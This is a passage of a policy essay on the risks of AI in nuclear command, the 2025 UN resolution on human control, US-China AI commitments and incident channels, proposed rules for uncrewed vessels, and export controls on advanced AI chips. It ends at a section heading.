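A false alarm in one country can also make the next false alarm in another country more dangerous, even if the second country's warning system hasn't changed. Suppose that state B's system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In quiet times, B's officers might put the chance of an attack on any given day at 1 in 100,000. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real, and they will rightly suspect the equipment. Now suppose that state A's software mistakes something harmless for an attack, A puts its forces on alert, and B notices. If B's officers raise their estimate to 1 in 100, they will put the chance that the same alarm is real at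 91%.

### Which of the nine are hardest to do without?

Much of the danger is between pairs of rivals. France's cooperation is not needed to stop a false alarm in Pakistan from starting a war with India, for example. But some of the nine nuclear-armed states have systems or doctrines that make their absence from any common rule especially worrying.

Russia inherited Perimeter, the Soviet system for semi-automatic retaliation, and in 2011 the commander of its missile forces said it was still in service. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build it, leaders had to switch the system on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear strikes and lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch passed to duty officers in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. If his account is right, Russia could promise to keep human control without changing Perimeter.

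Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. In the terms used above, Perimeter lowers v. This argument is reasonable when the system relies on a few simple conditions that its designers understood. It would be much weaker if Russia replaced those conditions with a model trained to recognise attacks, because nobody could be sure what the model would classify as an attack. The officers in the bunker, cut off from everyone else, would have little way to check.

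North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the country's command system. This may mean only that officers hold orders prepared in advance. Either way, the country's leaders evidently fear that an enemy will kill them before they can act, which is when automation looks most attractive.

India and Pakistan have the least time. A paper published in November 2026 by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes their May 2025 clash as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. It lasted only days but escalated quickly to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. This is evidence of how fast such a conflict can escalate, but it has no direct bearing on AI in nuclear command. Both governments also stopped fighting, which counts against the most pessimistic view of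 how leaders behave under pressure.

In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries were not in a crisis, and Pakistan did not fire back. If the same accident had happened during their conflict in May 2025, Pakistani officers would have had every reason to expect an attack.

In South Asia, India and Pakistan matter far more than the other seven nuclear-armed states. But they can't fully settle the matter between themselves, because India also plans against China, and China against the United States. An American advance in finding mobile missiles may therefore eventually give Pakistan a reason to launch faster. Any state's precautions do some good even if the other eight do nothing, but all nine would have to act to bring the risk of automated or mistaken launch close to zero.

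### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico tried to get all states to agree on a common rule by sponsoring the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other states how they implement those policies. The resolution isn't legally binding and created no new body or budget.

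On 1 December 2025, 118 states voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, and the other three abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the other three opponents.

| Nuclear-armed states | Vote | Main reason given | Does the resolution cite a promise of human control? |
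|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI | Yes |
| Russia | Against | Premature, and key terms undefined | No |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | | No |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-armed states | Yes |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Too narrow, and ignores differences between states | No |
| India | Abstained | | No |

The three Western governments opposed the text even though they had already promised what it demanded. They complained that it did not sufficiently reflect what AI could do for safety. This was more than a pretext, because other governments shared the complaint. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan explained its abstention by the need to balance risks and opportunities, and Switzerland, which voted in favour, also wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear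 war.

The lack of balance in the resolution on nuclear command probably doesn't explain the American vote by itself. In the same session, the United States opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US objection to "creating a global governance regime" for the technology. A better-balanced text on nuclear command might have won over the United Kingdom and France but not the United States.

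Russia gave the fullest reasons, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that nuclear AI should not be separated from the wider strategic balance and that the states with nuclear weapons should discuss it first. The delegate also said that governments have no common understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so any declaration would be open to many interpretations.

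The last point has some merit. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that, after more than ten years of international talks on autonomous weapons, states still disagree about whether the law already requires human control or whether such control is merely a good way to comply with it. But a government that wants to avoid any commitment can make the same point indefinitely. Other states can find out what Russia wants by offering it the talks among nuclear-armed states that it says should come first.

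Pakistan objected that the resolution covered only command systems and left out other dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons. According to Mennesson and Harjani, it also complained that the text overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and how much they disclose. Openness may be riskier for a country that, like Pakistan, has a smaller arsenal and a larger neighbour.

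Mexico had softened the draft to attract support. Egypt voted for it but told the committee it regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-armed states still did not support it. The concessions won over none of the nine states whose systems the resolution is about.

The resolution still gives AI in nuclear command a place on the agenda, and Mennesson and Harjani regard it as a first step towards regular talks and shared expectations. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more sceptical and emphasises rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The evidence so far better supports the sceptical view. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons again called for human control of these weapons, at a conference in New York that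 the nuclear powers did not attend (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*). States without nuclear weapons can repeat this demand every year, but they have no nuclear command systems to change.

### Is a promise that nobody can check worthless?

A sceptic would argue that outsiders can't inspect this software any more than they can inspect other military AI, so a government could promise not to automate, then do so anyway and lose nothing. On this view, the states that make the promise are probably the ones that never intended to automate.

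Much of this is correct, and no government should drop its own precautions because a rival has made such a promise. But verification matters most when a state can gain by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states with well-hidden nuclear forces agree to keep people in charge of launch, and one secretly takes people out of the decision. That state has mainly increased its own chance of starting a war by mistake. The other state is also in more danger, but it would gain nothing by doing the same. This argument fails for states that fear losing their forces in the first few minutes of a war, and those are the states whose promises outsiders would most like to check.

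A public promise can also change what happens inside the government that makes it. Officials have to translate it into contract terms, test requirements and drills. A programme manager offered a faster system has to explain how it complies. An officer who objects to a shortcut can cite a rule, and a legislator can ask about it at a hearing. The American act of 2024 would have to work this way, because it states a policy but provides for no foreign inspector.

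It is hard to know how much this achieves, because the procedures are secret and outsiders can't easily tell when a state has chosen not to build a system. It should work best where legislators and journalists can question the government, and so better in the United Kingdom or the United States than in Russia or North Korea. The wording also matters. Switzerland complained that the UN text did not address what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons. Without such a standard, a leader who has four minutes to decide and sees only one recommendation would still formally count as being in control.

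One state's promise may also encourage others to make their own. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that the American official Paul Dean said in a May 2024 briefing that Washington would welcome similar statements from China and Russia. China affirmed human control over nuclear use jointly with the United States that November. Russia had not done so when the General Assembly voted a year later. China may have had its own reasons, so the sequence doesn't prove that the invitation worked. Such a promise is poor evidence of what a rival is doing, but it isn't worthless, because it is fairly useful for controlling a state's own armed forces.

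### What can they still agree on after New START?

New START expired in February 2026. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend it largely to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about whether the US arsenal was sufficient given China's build-up. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft to the most basic principles. France has announced an increase in its arsenal. Perry World House doubts that the model of arms control between two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

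Perry World House is more hopeful about AI. It thinks agreements may be easier on questions that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other questions about either, and worry about military AI has created some momentum for cooperation. Agreement may also be easier because a rule on human control doesn't require anyone to give up a warhead, so the parties needn't first settle how many warheads each of the three may have.

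According to Perry World House, governments have two real but often overstated reasons to hesitate over an agreement. AI changes quickly, so an agreement might soon be out of date, and private companies develop much of it. But how soon an agreement becomes outdated depends on how fast armed forces can absorb the technology. They are slow, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that remain in flux for years. Commercial development can even help, because standards and testing practices for civilian AI are partly public, and governments can refer to them without revealing a classified programme.

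The point that armed forces move slowly is plausible for nuclear command, where equipment stays in service for decades. It has been weaker since June 2026, because NSPM-11 is meant to shorten that delay. The point about public standards seems stronger. Washington and Moscow could both require a published test for manipulated data, for example, without having to show each other the results.

By this reasoning, states are most likely to describe what they do and least likely to accept limits that others must verify. A government can publish a national policy on human control on its own. India and Pakistan could each do so, but Israel hardly could, because it does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. This is one reason not to make any plan depend on all nine nuclear-armed states.

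A shared vocabulary would need to involve more states, and it would directly address Russia's complaint. In 2015, the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) set a precedent by publishing a joint glossary of nuclear terms. It took years and did not change any state's arsenal, but it showed that the five can agree on definitions. The other four nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, did not take part.

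Agreements to report false alarms could start between pairs of nuclear-armed states. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and Russia must notify each other if their warning systems detect unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar duty to report serious software failures would reduce the chance that one side mistakes the other's sudden alert for preparation to attack. It would also require a state to admit a weakness to an enemy during a crisis, so the two sides would have to set up the channel and agree on the wording beforehand.

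Inspecting the AI inside warning systems looks infeasible for now. Perry World House has begun a project to identify which measures could gain support in the shorter and longer term. It plans to pay particular attention to what China might accept, because China is now a nuclear peer and, with the United States, a leader in AI.

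## What can the United States and China achieve between them?

The United States and China can do a good deal to prevent an accidental war between them without any other government signing an agreement. If an American drone rams a Chinese frigate, or Chinese software mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, officials in Washington and Beijing will decide how to respond. The two countries' leaders have made several short commitments on AI since 2024, but the public knows of the broadest only from one American official's remarks.

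### The record since 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The promise is narrow because it covers only the final decision, not the warning software and intelligence analysis that shape it. Still, both leaders agreed on the same wording about that decision, and the two countries have not clearly reached a similar agreement since.

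Little happened for the next eighteen months. President Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, and China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation. They did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and to move the subject to working-level experts. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

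The details came with Xi's state visit to Washington in September, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had prepared for the weekend before. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, but most researchers reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but that Beijing kept the old one.

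The difference in names is probably harmless. A bigger problem is that nobody has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* added that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel may not be a military one. Treasury Secretary Bessent described it as a way for either side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, and the two governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

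Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent described a new understanding on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives his remarks in full. He first described an agreement to keep people involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then a narrower one that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he settled on the narrower version, that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

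China has not publicly confirmed this. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. Beijing may still accept what Bessent described. In March a Chinese defence spokesperson said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But the spokesperson was stating China's position in response to a question about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies, and made no promise to Washington.

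| Date | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same, affirmed jointly |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on "SI" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on "AI" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved (Bessent) | AI "always remains under human control" (Xi) |

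In the September texts, the two governments also promised a further exchange, "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi did raise AI in Shenzhen, so the governments may count that meeting as the exchange. Neither appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where unresolved tariff issues will leave less time for AI. They have also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but have not said whether it will cover military AI.

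So far, the two countries have one clear promise about nuclear weapons, a channel without public rules and a broader promise that only one side has described. Lonergan points out that the September arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power, and suggests judging them as confidence-building measures. By that standard, they have to make accidents easier to recognise as accidents, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did at sea, but they don't have to restrain either country.

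### How an agreement between two navies works

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly harassed one another. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Either navy could have mistaken such an incident for the start of an attack.

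The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It left the number of ships and weapons alone and regulated how crews behaved when they met. Suppose an American destroyer is following a Soviet cruiser:

1. The destroyer must stay well clear and must not disrupt the manoeuvres of the cruiser's formation.
2. Neither ship may simulate an attack by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other.
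3. The ships use agreed signals to show what they are about to do, and each side warns mariners several days ahead of exercises that could endanger shipping.
4. If something goes wrong anyway, the naval attachés exchange information about it. Officers from both navies also meet every year to go through the incidents.

The second rule shows why this helps. Before 1972, a captain who saw a gun turn towards the ship could not tell whether the gunner was bored or about to attack. Once both navies had forbidden aiming guns this way, a crew that did it was either badly disciplined or a real threat, and the other captain could complain through an established channel. Captains could also easily check compliance from the bridge. A navy that broke the rules could expect the same treatment in return, so both had a reason to keep them. Because the two fleets were mostly a danger to each other, it did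 not matter much whether other countries, such as Brazil or Sweden, joined.

American officers credited the agreement with a marked fall in serious incidents. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and although some crews broke the rules, neither side opened fire. However, relations between Washington and Moscow were generally improving in 1972, so the agreement can't be credited with all of this. It also didn't stop deliberate acts, such as in 1988, when two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to contest their right to be there.

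### Rules for vessels without crews

Researchers have proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would serve the same purpose for drones and robotic ships. CNAS tested the idea at a workshop in Washington in 2023 with current and former American officials, retired and serving officers, diplomats, academics and staff from AI companies. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* gives the fullest account. The organization is not a neutral source, since it gave the project a $100,000 grant and helped to arrange another of the same size, but its account is specific about what the participants discussed.

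A draft paper for the workshop looked five to fifteen years ahead, at encounters between American and Chinese forces in the air and at sea. It covered all uncrewed systems, including remotely piloted ones. A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous one only in its software, which nobody can see from a distance. Many drones also switch to autonomous operation when an enemy jams their communications. An agreement limited to autonomous vessels would therefore leave each navy guessing which of the other's vessels it covered.

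The participants found a gap in the existing rules. The United States and China signed memoranda in 2014 and 2015 on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. To define a military vessel, the 2014 memorandum refers to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and to a code that Pacific navies use for unplanned encounters. The convention's definition of a warship requires an officer in command and a crew under military discipline. An uncrewed vessel has neither on board, so the memoranda seem to leave it out. This gap would be easy to fix, because the two governments could amend the definition without giving up any drones.

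Workshop participants also raised harder questions: whether autonomous vessels should carry a mark or send a standard signal to show how autonomous they are, whether some areas should be closed to them, and whether following the ordinary rules for preventing collisions at sea is enough. In one way, such rules suit software better than crews, because a navy can change the behaviour of its whole drone fleet at once by programming in a safe distance, whereas captains differ in temper and skill. But a mistake in the program would also affect the whole fleet.

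Either government could adopt a "shoot second" policy without negotiation by declaring that its armed autonomous systems will never fire first but will return fire. If both sides follow it, a drone that misreads an unusual manoeuvre will hold its fire, and shooting can begin only after a malfunction, a human order or a false report of incoming fire. The policy is easier to accept for drones than for crewed ships, because waiting usually risks a machine rather than lives. It is less attractive if the first salvo could destroy an entire swarm. It also needs a definition of being fired upon, because programmers must decide in advance whether a drone may shoot after being blinded by a laser or rammed by a fishing boat.

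Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution then ran an exercise set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. China and the United States both had many autonomous systems in the area and were close to war. Groups of participants worked out how the crisis might develop with different confidence-building measures already in place. Founders Pledge reports that the exercise exposed weaknesses in the draft but does not say which measures helped, and the organisers held the workshop under confidentiality rules. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. The workshop is good evidence that the existing rules have gaps, but much weaker evidence that an agreement would stop such a crisis.

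### Which crises should come first?

The United States and China distrust each other too much to negotiate about every use of military AI at once. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and some of its members have proposed ways to choose what to negotiate about. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-driven crisis into four phases. Suppose the software of a Chinese surveillance drone has an undetected fault (initiation). The drone turns towards an American destroyer (action), and the collision kills two sailors (effect). The destroyer's captain shoots down the other drones nearby (response). If the captain relies on AI to find them, the response can also go wrong and start a second crisis.

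A crisis can begin with a technical failure or with a government's decision to use a system in a provocative way, and Sisson lists several types of each. Sisson then offers three ways to rank the possible crises:

- By risk, meaning the probability of a crisis multiplied by the seriousness of its harm.
- By the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a given type of system could cause one.
- By maturity, meaning how soon armed forces will be able to use the system.

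Nobody knows the probabilities needed to rank these risks in the obvious way, by multiplying probability by harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision between drones has a 10% chance each year and that one in a thousand such collisions leads to a war that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that a false nuclear warning produced by AI would lead to a war that kills 100 million. If the yearly chance of that war is one in 10,000, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year and the nuclear risk ranks far higher. If the chance is one in ten million, the toll is 10 and the drone risk ranks higher. American and Chinese officials have no data to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

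The other two rankings avoid this problem but have others. Officials can count only the scenarios they foresee, and a ranking by maturity might miss a technology that suddenly improves. Sisson concedes that there is no basis for trusting one method over another. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, would start with systems close to deployment and keep watching the newer ones. This seems the most practical advice, as long as nuclear command stays on the list whatever its estimated probability. The method does not determine what the two governments should do, but officials who disagree about that might still agree on which question to discuss, and they could discuss it without revealing a secret programme.

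Two members of the dialogue published more concrete proposals in September 2026, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. As AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises them, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems, protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone investigated.

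Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. The official incident channel followed about two weeks later and resembles Jiang's hotline, but Bessent's team may well have had the idea independently. The proposal on cyberattacks is the more valuable of the two. The 2024 promise does not stop software from blinding a rival's warning system, and a government that suddenly loses its radar has reason to fear that missiles are coming. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who replied to Sisson's earlier paper, suggested adding a similar pledge to the 2024 promise. Kahl also wanted each side to notify the other of drone swarm exercises, and both to agree on ways to check that a voice on the crisis line is a real official's and not an AI imitation.

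### Will anyone answer the hotline?

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains that junior Chinese officers have no authority to act on their own. Nobody talks to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days, and a crisis between military AI systems could be over by then.

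The main purpose of an incident channel is to let the side whose system failed warn the other, which needs only to read the message. This is an advantage over the older hotline. But a government that attacked on purpose might also claim an accident, so the recipient has to decide how much to believe. Suppose an American drone fires on a Chinese ship, and officers in Beijing think a fault and an order are equally likely. The table uses invented probabilities to show how their view should change.

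| What Beijing observes within an hour | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after a deliberate attack | Resulting belief that the attack was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message calling it an accident | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| No message | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| A message, and all American drones nearby withdraw | 80% | 10% | 11% |

A message alone barely helps, since a liar could send it too. It helps much more if the sender also withdraws its forces, because few attackers would give up their position an hour after striking. The two governments could therefore make the channel more useful by agreeing in advance on what a sender should do as well as write.

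The second row shows the risk of having a channel and not using it. Once Beijing expects a message after an accident, American silence looks like guilt. If Beijing usually says nothing for a day whatever has happened, Americans should not read its silence as a sign of hostility or of anything else, though they would still lack the information they need. Pre-approved messages that a duty officer could send without consulting the leadership would help, but Xi would have to delegate that authority, and nothing in the September texts suggests that he will.

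The two countries would also have to settle who answers a hotline. China handles AI through its foreign ministry's arms control department, which also covers nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility, and the Treasury has led the talks. Freeman's objection is a strong argument against relying on a hotline in the first hour of a crisis. It is a weaker argument against having a hotline at all, since many crises last for days and even a late explanation may prevent a second round of retaliation.

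### What do "major" and "involved" mean?

People were involved in choosing more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran, so the American campaign would probably comply with the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent describes it. A commander who approved an operation in the morning and left a swarm to select its targets for the rest of the day would probably comply too, because a human was involved in launching it. The word "major" is also unclear, since sinking a patrol boat is a minor action in a large war but might also start one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

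Chinese experts see the problem too. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Sun observes that in many systems the human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene, and thinks governments should have to demonstrate their control. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has made a modest start with parallel American and Chinese glossaries. Its experts published the first terms in August 2024 and nine more in March 2025, according to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). They added only one term in January 2026, and at that pace official definitions will take years.

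An agreement can work even if its wording is vague. The 1972 agreement told ships to stay "well clear" without giving a distance, and the navies used their annual meetings to argue about what that meant in particular cases. This would be harder to do with military AI. An admiral could see how close the other ship had come, but Kahl notes that an outsider can hardly tell which military drones or satellites use AI at all.

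Cheating is also more tempting here than with nuclear launch, where a country with well-hidden missiles has little to gain from it. A navy that secretly lets its drones choose targets might win a battle by reacting faster than an opponent that waits for human approval. The Shenzhen understanding would therefore need verification more than the 2024 promise does, and it would be just as hard to verify. Distrust over other matters adds to the difficulty. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the summit.

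The two governments could answer part of the objection by replacing the general promise with narrow ones about visible behaviour. For example, Kahl's list includes a rule that a person must authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, such as when one side's aircraft intercept the other's. Outsiders could see whether anyone fired, though not whether a person had authorised it, and each side could then ask the other to name the officer who gave the order. A government that could not name one would be admitting that it had broken the rule or lost control of its weapons.

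### Other fleets in the same waters

Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan operate their own drones near China, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind them. The CNAS exercise began with Chinese harassment of the Philippines. If a Philippine drone sank a Chinese coastguard vessel and China struck back, the United States would have to decide whether its defence treaty with Manila required it to fight, even though every American drone had complied with the agreement.

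The Cold War suggests that an agreement between two powers can be useful on its own and later serve as a model for others. The 1972 American agreement with the Soviet Union on naval encounters did not cover British ships, which also met Soviet ones. Britain signed its own version with Moscow in 1986, and several other American allies did the same in the following years. But the first ally took fourteen years to follow, and cheap drones are spreading much faster than warships did.

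Japan and the Philippines could move sooner. Both belong, with China and the United States, to the group of Pacific navies that adopted the code for unplanned encounters in 2014, and the group could extend that code to uncrewed vessels. Japan and China also opened a defence hotline in 2023. An American message that a drone belonged to someone else would be useful if Beijing believed it. Beijing would find it harder to believe when allies fly American models, so visible national markings may matter more than any declaration about autonomy.

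Taiwan is the most difficult case. It is not in the group that adopted the code, and Beijing, which regards it as part of China, would refuse to sign anything that treated Taiwan as a state. Taiwan could announce a "shoot second" policy on its own, or follow American rules without signing them. But China might not reciprocate, and Taiwan has better reason than the United States to fear that the first salvo would be decisive.

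Who must cooperate therefore depends on the accident. For a false nuclear warning between the United States and China, only those two need to cooperate. For a collision near the Spratly Islands, the Philippines probably needs to be included too, and for one in the Taiwan Strait, the two countries need to include Taiwan's government, which China will not recognise.

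## Which states can restrict the supply of advanced chips?

Unlike an agreement between Washington and Beijing, a restriction on chips does not need China's consent. If enough chip-supplying states refuse to sell, China has to train and run its AI on fewer or slower chips. How many states must refuse depends on what each state's firms make and whether anyone else can make it too.

### How an AI chip is made

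CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 or more times before the chip reaches its final customer. Most of those inputs have several sellers, and the exceptions fall within five steps of the supply chain.

1. Engineers design the processor. Nvidia leads this business, and its main rivals, such as AMD and Google, are American too. Nvidia's data-centre division took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Most of the design software is also American.
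2. A lithography machine prints the circuits onto a silicon disc with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML has 100% of the market for machines that use it. ASML depends in turn on two German suppliers, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Machines that use deep ultraviolet light are a generation older, and Nikon and Canon in Japan make them as well.
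3. A factory builds up the chip layer by layer. Taiwan's TSMC produces over 90% of the world's advanced chips, with Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States as the nearest alternatives. All three rely on etching, coating and inspection machines that come mainly from American and Japanese firms.
4. Other factories make the memory. An AI processor would sit idle without a fast supply of data, so it works beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the most advanced kind. South Korea has about half of the world's capacity for DRAM, the type of chip in these stacks.
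5. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC does much of this itself for AI chips, and ASE, another Taiwanese firm, is also important. China has large packaging companies of its own, so this is probably the easiest step for it to replace.

The shares for TSMC and South Korea date from early 2025.

### Buying, making and renting

China can buy finished chips, make its own, or rent computing power from a data centre in another country. A coalition that wants to limit China's AI has to close all three routes, because if it closes only one, Chinese buyers will turn to the others.

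Closing a single route takes fewer states than the length of the supply chain suggests. A chip with one step missing is useless, so the coalition needs to block only one step, but everyone who can perform that step has to refuse. Let d be 1 for a supplier that refuses and 0 for one that sells. Then, for one route,

denial = the maximum, over all steps, of (the minimum of d among the suppliers at that step).

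Blocking any one step of the supply chain can restrict China's access to advanced chips (the best-shot rule), but every country that can supply that step must take part (the weakest-link rule). The Netherlands alone can keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, but it needs Japan's help to keep out deep ultraviolet machines. South Korea and the United States must both refuse to supply high-bandwidth memory. The United States can stop Nvidia's sales to China by itself. Taiwan could also stop them alone by forbidding TSMC to make chips for Chinese buyers.

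The formula doesn't account for time, because a refusal to sell stops new sales, but the machines already in Chinese factories keep working as long as someone supplies spare parts. Renting also increases the number of states that matter, since any country that hosts a data centre full of Nvidia processors can rent them out. A limit on rented computing may therefore fail without the cooperation of states like Malaysia, even though Malaysia doesn't supply chips.

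### What each government's law allows

An export control can apply to listed goods, named buyers, particular uses, or services such as repairs. American law covers all four and can target China specifically. It also applies abroad through the foreign direct product rule, under which a foreign-made product needs an American licence if American technology helped to make it. Since December 2024 the rule has covered some chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment. According to CSIS, practically every chip is made with such equipment.

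| State | What its firms control | Legal power over exports, early 2025 | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, much factory equipment, some memory | Goods, named buyers, uses and services, including many foreign-made goods | Controls on chips and equipment since 2022, memory since 2024, rented computing since November 2026 |
| Taiwan | Over 90% of advanced chip production, and packaging | Goods and named buyers; can single out China for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment | Screens investment in Chinese chip plants and key engineers' travel to China |
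| Netherlands | All extreme ultraviolet machines | Goods, including its own additions to the EU list; no list of named buyers | Held back the most advanced machines from 2019; wider controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| Japan | Factory equipment and materials | Goods, including its own additions; named buyers only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Controls on 23 types of equipment from July 2023, with later additions |
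| South Korea | About half of DRAM capacity, and most high-bandwidth memory | Goods; since August 2024 the law may let it follow a small group of states | No advanced chip controls beyond the multilateral lists by March 2025 |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for ASML | Goods, including its own additions; no list of named buyers | Added some inspection and etching equipment in July 2024; reluctant to block Zeiss parts |

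All six states can add chips or chipmaking machines to their export control lists. The Netherlands and Japan did so in 2023 under existing laws, Japan's dating from 1949. Limited legal powers therefore explain only part of the allies' caution.

However, firms can get around export controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese law had no equivalent of the American rule on foreign-made products, so Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea and kept supplying their customers. Dutch or Japanese controls on exports to China could fail in the same way.

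### How the controls grew

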